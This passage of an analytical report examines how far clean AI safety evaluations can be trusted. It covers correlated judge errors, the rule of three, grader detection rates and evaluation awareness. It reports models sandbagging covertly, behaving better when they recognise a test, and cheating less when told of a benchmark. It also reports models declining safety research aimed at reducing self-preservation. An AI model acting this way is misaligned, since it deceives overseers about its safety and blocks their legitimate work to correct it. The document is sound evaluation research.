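In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright asked a similar question about safety arguments in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*. They considered a safety case with two legs that used different kinds of evidence. One was based on statistical testing and the other on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt about the claim to a third of what it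 had been, which would raise a reader's confidence from 85% to 95%.

Despite this gain, the two legs can still share assumptions. A proof that a program meets its specification is no help if the specification is wrong, and tests will miss the same error if their expected answers come from that specification. Littlewood and Wright also found cases where entirely favorable evidence from a second leg lowered confidence in the claim, much as a second pass does in Claveau and Grenier's example. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when experts assess real systems.

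### How often language models make the same mistakes

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues give the most detailed measurements for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
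|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of the agreement comes from models being built on one another. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

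These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. Test writers usually include wrong answers that look tempting, so even unrelated models would not choose among them at random. Some questions also have a wrong answer marked as correct, and two accurate models will then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. This may partly explain why the more accurate models in the study agreed most. However, two other 2025 studies cited by Kim and colleagues also found similarities between models. Goel and colleagues found, with a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble one another much more than different people's do.

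For judges that only decide between "harmful" and "harmless", the important figure is how often they are wrong about the same response, since two such judges always agree when both are wrong. A second part of the study comes closer to measuring this. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The ratings were subjective, so some of that correlation may reflect the human raters' preferences.

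Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm picks one of these models at random and interviews the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices were unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been poor matches for the job, which every firm described in the same way, so the models did not necessarily make the same mistake about all of them.

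When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge scored less accurate models too high because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, since they got no credit for questions the judge had got wrong. A developer that uses its strongest model to grade a weaker one should therefore expect some inflation, possibly in every row of a breakdown.

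Extra judges add less evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A pass from one judge has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 in favor of the response being harmless. Two passes would have a ratio of about 90 if the judges' errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is only about 17, and 5.5% of harmful responses get past both judges instead of 1%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the design-effect formula. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

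Choosing judges from different companies does fairly little to reduce the errors they share. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 7 points, with another 8 for models that shared a basic architecture. Using less accurate judges would make the errors more varied but also more frequent.

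A check that doesn't rely on a language model to read the text is more likely to have different faults from a model judge. For an agent with tools, a program can check whether a file is missing or a message went out. A person can reread a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. Neither can fully replace the judge, because such a program won't detect bad medical advice, and a person may miss the same subtle harms that the judge does.

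The developer can measure how much a second check adds if it has a set of responses it knows to be harmful. Suppose two judges each miss 50 out of 500. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 5 of the same responses. If they both miss the same 28, the second judge catches only 22 of the 50 the first missed.

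## What does a record without failures show about rare or concealed behaviour?

If two judges both miss a harmful response, the results don't show it. A table without failures can come from a model that never does harm, or from one whose failures were too rare to appear in the test or too subtle for the judges to notice.

Suppose none of the 6,000 responses in the invented evaluation had been harmful, instead of 120. The usual standard error would then be zero, so statisticians use a different calculation for this case.

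### The rule of three

If the true harm rate is *p* and the *n* responses are independent, the probability of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 6,000 independent responses, the limit is 0.05%, which still allows up to 500 harmful responses per million.

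The limit depends heavily on the unit of analysis. In the table below, a family, context or training run "fails" if it produces any harmful response in a test of the same size.

| Unit | Number without a failure | 95% upper limit | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 6,000 | 0.05% | Harm rate, if all responses are independent |
| Prompt family | 40 | 7.2% | Share of new families in which the model would fail |
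| Deployment context | 10 | 26% | Share of new contexts in which the model would fail |
| Model | 1 | 95% | Share of new training runs whose model would fail |

The 0.05% limit applies to further responses of the same kind as those tested. The 7.2% limit applies to new kinds of request, and it bounds the share of families that fail rather than the share of responses that are harmful. A family fails whether one or all of its 150 responses are harmful. Each limit is valid only if the responses or families tested are a random sample of the population it describes.

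To convert the share of failing families into a harm rate, an analyst needs to know how similar results are within a family (ρ). Every score in a clean record is zero, so there is no variation from which to calculate ρ, and the analyst has to use a value from earlier tests. With ρ = 0.1, a beta-binomial model, a standard choice for grouped yes-or-no results, gives an upper limit of about 0.28% for the average harm rate, nearly six times the limit for independent responses. Allowing for differences between contexts would raise the limit further.

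Kaur's warning about effective sample sizes applies here, because putting the effective size of 377 into the rule of three would give a limit of 0.8%, almost three times the correct limit.

### How far can a clean record shift the odds?

An upper limit doesn't show how much a clean record should change anyone's mind. For that, Kaur defines an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a fixed testing budget. When the prompts are fixed in advance, the most reassuring result possible is no failures, so the ceiling on reassurance is the likelihood ratio for a clean record:

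Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]*ⁿ*,

where *p*ᵤ is the higher harm rate and *p*ₛ the lower one. Kaur puts the higher rate on top, so a ratio below 1 favors the lower rate.

The public test set AdvBench has 520 prompts. A record with no failures on that many prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so a reader who began at even odds between the two rates would be only 56% confident in the lower one. The same record favors a rate of 0.05% over one of 1% by about 140 to 1. It is therefore good evidence against a fairly dangerous model but hardly distinguishes two fairly safe ones. Kaur concentrates on halving the rate because safety reports most often claim a reduction of about that size.

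The next table, converted from Kaur's figures, shows what 520 independent prompts can say about a rate and half that rate.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
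| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur calculates that one failure is stronger evidence than a clean record when the higher rate is below about 0.13%, and weaker evidence above it. The second finding is less striking than it sounds because a single failure can also be reassuring. At a rate of 1%, for example, a model should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean record stronger, only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

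When one very low failure rate is twice another, a single failure favors the higher rate by at most 2 to 1, because doubling the rate only doubles the chance of a failure. A failure is much stronger evidence against the claim that the model is incapable of some harmful output. If testers reproduce the output with a procedure that has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the likelihood ratio against that claim is 100, while a record without failures barely changes how likely the claim is.

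A larger test raises the limit on how strongly a record without failures can favor a lower failure rate, but it doesn't raise the limit that a shared artifact imposes. If the 6,000 clean responses in the invented evaluation were independent, they would favor a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by 20 to 1. With a ρ of 0.1 within families, the beta-binomial model gives only 1.7 to 1. Rarer harms require impractical numbers of prompts. To favor half a given rate over the full rate by 10 to 1, a clean test needs 458 independent prompts when the full rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum, which can't give even 2 to 1 if the full rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

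A more searching test can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a team of experts, adapting its attack as it goes, would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign, which counts as a single trial however many prompts it includes, then favors the acceptable model by 9 to 1. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure favors the acceptable model by only 1.5 to 1. Kaur invented these rates. To estimate the actual success rate against dangerous models, testers have to run the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

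Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur says its mathematics is elementary and the bound behind it dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, not measurements of the benchmarks discussed. Both main results require roughly independent trials, and Kaur accepts that adaptive testing might find rare harms more efficiently than those results allow. The rate at which a procedure succeeds against acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and none of these limits makes it wrong, but a developer who uses it has to defend the inputs.

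### Failures that the test doesn't record

The rule of three assumes that the graders notice every harmful response. If they notice only a share *d*, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). For the 6,000 clean responses, treated as independent, the limit is 0.1% if the graders catch half of the harmful responses and 5% if they catch one in a hundred.

Estimating *d* requires responses already known to be harmful, and there may be no confirmed examples of behavior that a model conceals. One such behavior is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Transformer quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as saying of possible covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". If so, a test would probably find no covert sandbagging whether or not the model was doing it. That result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and more runs of the same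 test would add little evidence.

Records from real use have the same weakness. Bouke (2026) points out in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that estimated rates are too low when monitoring misses some events.

### A limit covers only requests like those in the test

Even with a perfect grader, the limit doesn't apply to kinds of request that the test leaves out. Suppose a model responds harmfully to only one kind of request. That kind makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts that a developer might write, but a tenth of what users send. A test with 600 prompts will almost certainly miss it. If the model responds harmfully to half of those requests, its harm rate in use is 5%, a hundred times the limit from 6,000 clean responses.

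Kaur therefore concludes that we can't infer anything about deployment from a clean test without some assumption that links the two. A simple one is that no kind of request is more than *w* times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most *w* times the rate in the test, so with *w* = 10, an upper limit of 0.05% in the test becomes 0.5% in use. No value of *w* is large enough if the test leaves out a kind of request that occurs in real use.

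Kaur compared the text of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries to see how well public tests match real use. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is to be expected, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A comparison with real attempts at misuse would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

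OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, reports a record without failures. OpenAI built a test around the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Unless the test was tiny, chance can't explain that difference, so it is good evidence that Astra does better than Sol on tasks of this kind. The upper limit on Astra's rate depends on the number of independent cases. It would be 5.8% with 50 cases and 0.6% with 500, and would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

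### No sabotage in any scenario

A model may detect that it is being tested even when the test prompts match real requests in content. If this changes its behavior, it is a common cause that can affect the results in every cell.

AISI tried to address this problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. The researchers combined these factors, except that they didn't run the general research scenarios with the assistant working alone.

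Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage in any scenario. A language model acting as grader flagged a few transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every one in the sample to be a false alarm. That review doesn't show how often the grader would miss real sabotage. Souly and colleagues say the grader was hard to tune without any confirmed cases, so the evaluation has no measured value for *d*.

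Varying the four factors still showed what affected the models' refusals. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help with research they found concerning, such as work to reduce a model's self-preservation. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, and telling the assistant that the research would change it made no overall difference. The refusals also weaken the evidence about sabotage, because a model that declines a task has less opportunity to sabotage it.

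The scenarios had more in common than their labels suggest, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages and the results of the assistant's tool calls in all of them. If its simulations had some unnatural feature, the assistant could have reacted to it in every combination of factors. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.5 because it had seemed best in early tests, and they built a more realistic setup for it modeled on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. When models compared a real transcript of an ordinary coding task with a simulated one, even the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the stakes seemed unusually high.

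| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These rates are only a rough guide to how often the models recognized a test. A model may notice a test without saying so, and Anthropic, discussing its own audits, treats a transcript with no such remark as weak evidence that the model hadn't noticed. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning. A model may also mention that it could be in a test and then carry on as if the situation were real, which Souly and colleagues often saw. Sonnet 4.5, in its role as evaluator, could go back and restart a conversation when the assistant became suspicious. The rates in the table average over all versions of each conversation, and the rate in the final versions was generally lower.

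Souly and colleagues call the result initial evidence that Opus 4.5 doesn't tend to sabotage safety research. They say they might miss a model that sabotages it only under conditions their scenarios didn't include. They tested a limited set of research tasks and no other route to serious harm, and they expect more capable models to recognize such scenarios more easily.

### Does recognizing a test change what a model does?

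A model's ability to recognize tests weakens a clean record as evidence only if it changes how the model behaves. Experiments have found effects on behavior in both directions.

OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate for one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%, but that the models' greater awareness of testing may have distorted the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

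Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that represents being tested. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behavior, mainly going along with misuse and harmful system prompts, and otherwise had limited effects. Anthropic suggested that its tests may make the model look safer than it is, or that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same with real users.

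Later models seem more aware of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic inspected Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the audited model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's, which count spoken or written mentions. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much those choices changed the model's behavior, or whether they made it look better or worse. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the audit results.

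A small outside experiment suggests that a model can misbehave much less when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards), but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. If recognizing a test always cut a model's harm rate to a fifth, roughly the drop for Fable 5.2, a limit of 0.05% from a recognized test would mean 0.25% in real use. But peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days. The chart of these results covers a single environment, and telling a model about a test may not have the same effect as letting it work that out.

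### More than one kind of awareness

A single awareness score may not be enough to show how far to discount a model's test results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures across 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The measures included how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones, how clearly its internal activity separates the two, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes its answer. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant. Models that were better at recognizing test transcripts were less affected by framing, with a correlation of −0.79.

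That correlation remains significant after correcting for testing 15 pairs. It is less certain that the other pairs are uncorrelated, because with 32 to 36 models a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. Many of the models also did little better than chance at recognizing tests, and noisy scores make any correlation look weaker. Larger commercial models may differ too. Still, correlations such as −0.11 and −0.18 between measures that researchers had treated as interchangeable are a good reason not to rely on only one of them.

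Part of the explanation is that some models recognize the format of a test, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than its purpose. The best model scored 0.714 at distinguishing tests from non-tests in ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.622 when Nayan and colleagues varied format and purpose separately. Rewording the questions made some models' answers much worse, but a simple classifier applied to their internal activity could still tell tests from non-tests almost perfectly. A model's answers can therefore show much less awareness than its internal activity does.

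Nayan and colleagues' results give mixed support for their description of benchmark scores as optimistic. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. In one model, strengthening the internal signal for "evaluation" made harmful compliance more common and strengthening the one for "deployment" made it less common, so a test that this model recognized could overstate the danger.

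### Comparing tests with real use

OpenAI found a difference in the same direction when it compared its own models' behaviour in a test and in production. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly matching cases from anonymized records of OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

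The models' behaviour seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they noticed they were being tested. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it respected them 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warnings for an attack. The guesses were not randomly assigned, so the cases that led to wrong guesses may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen add that the test only approximates real cases and that six models is a small sample.

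OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rates. But a record without failures can only put an upper limit on how often a model fails in production if the test's rates also carry over to production.

Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has made its tests more realistic by starting them from real internal transcripts. Anthropic also says that its measures are imperfect and may undercount how often its models recognize tests. Monitoring real use avoids much of this problem and can cover far more cases. If a developer checked a million independent conversations and found no harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations at 0.0003%.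 If the monitor caught only one harmful conversation in ten, the limit would be 0.003%.
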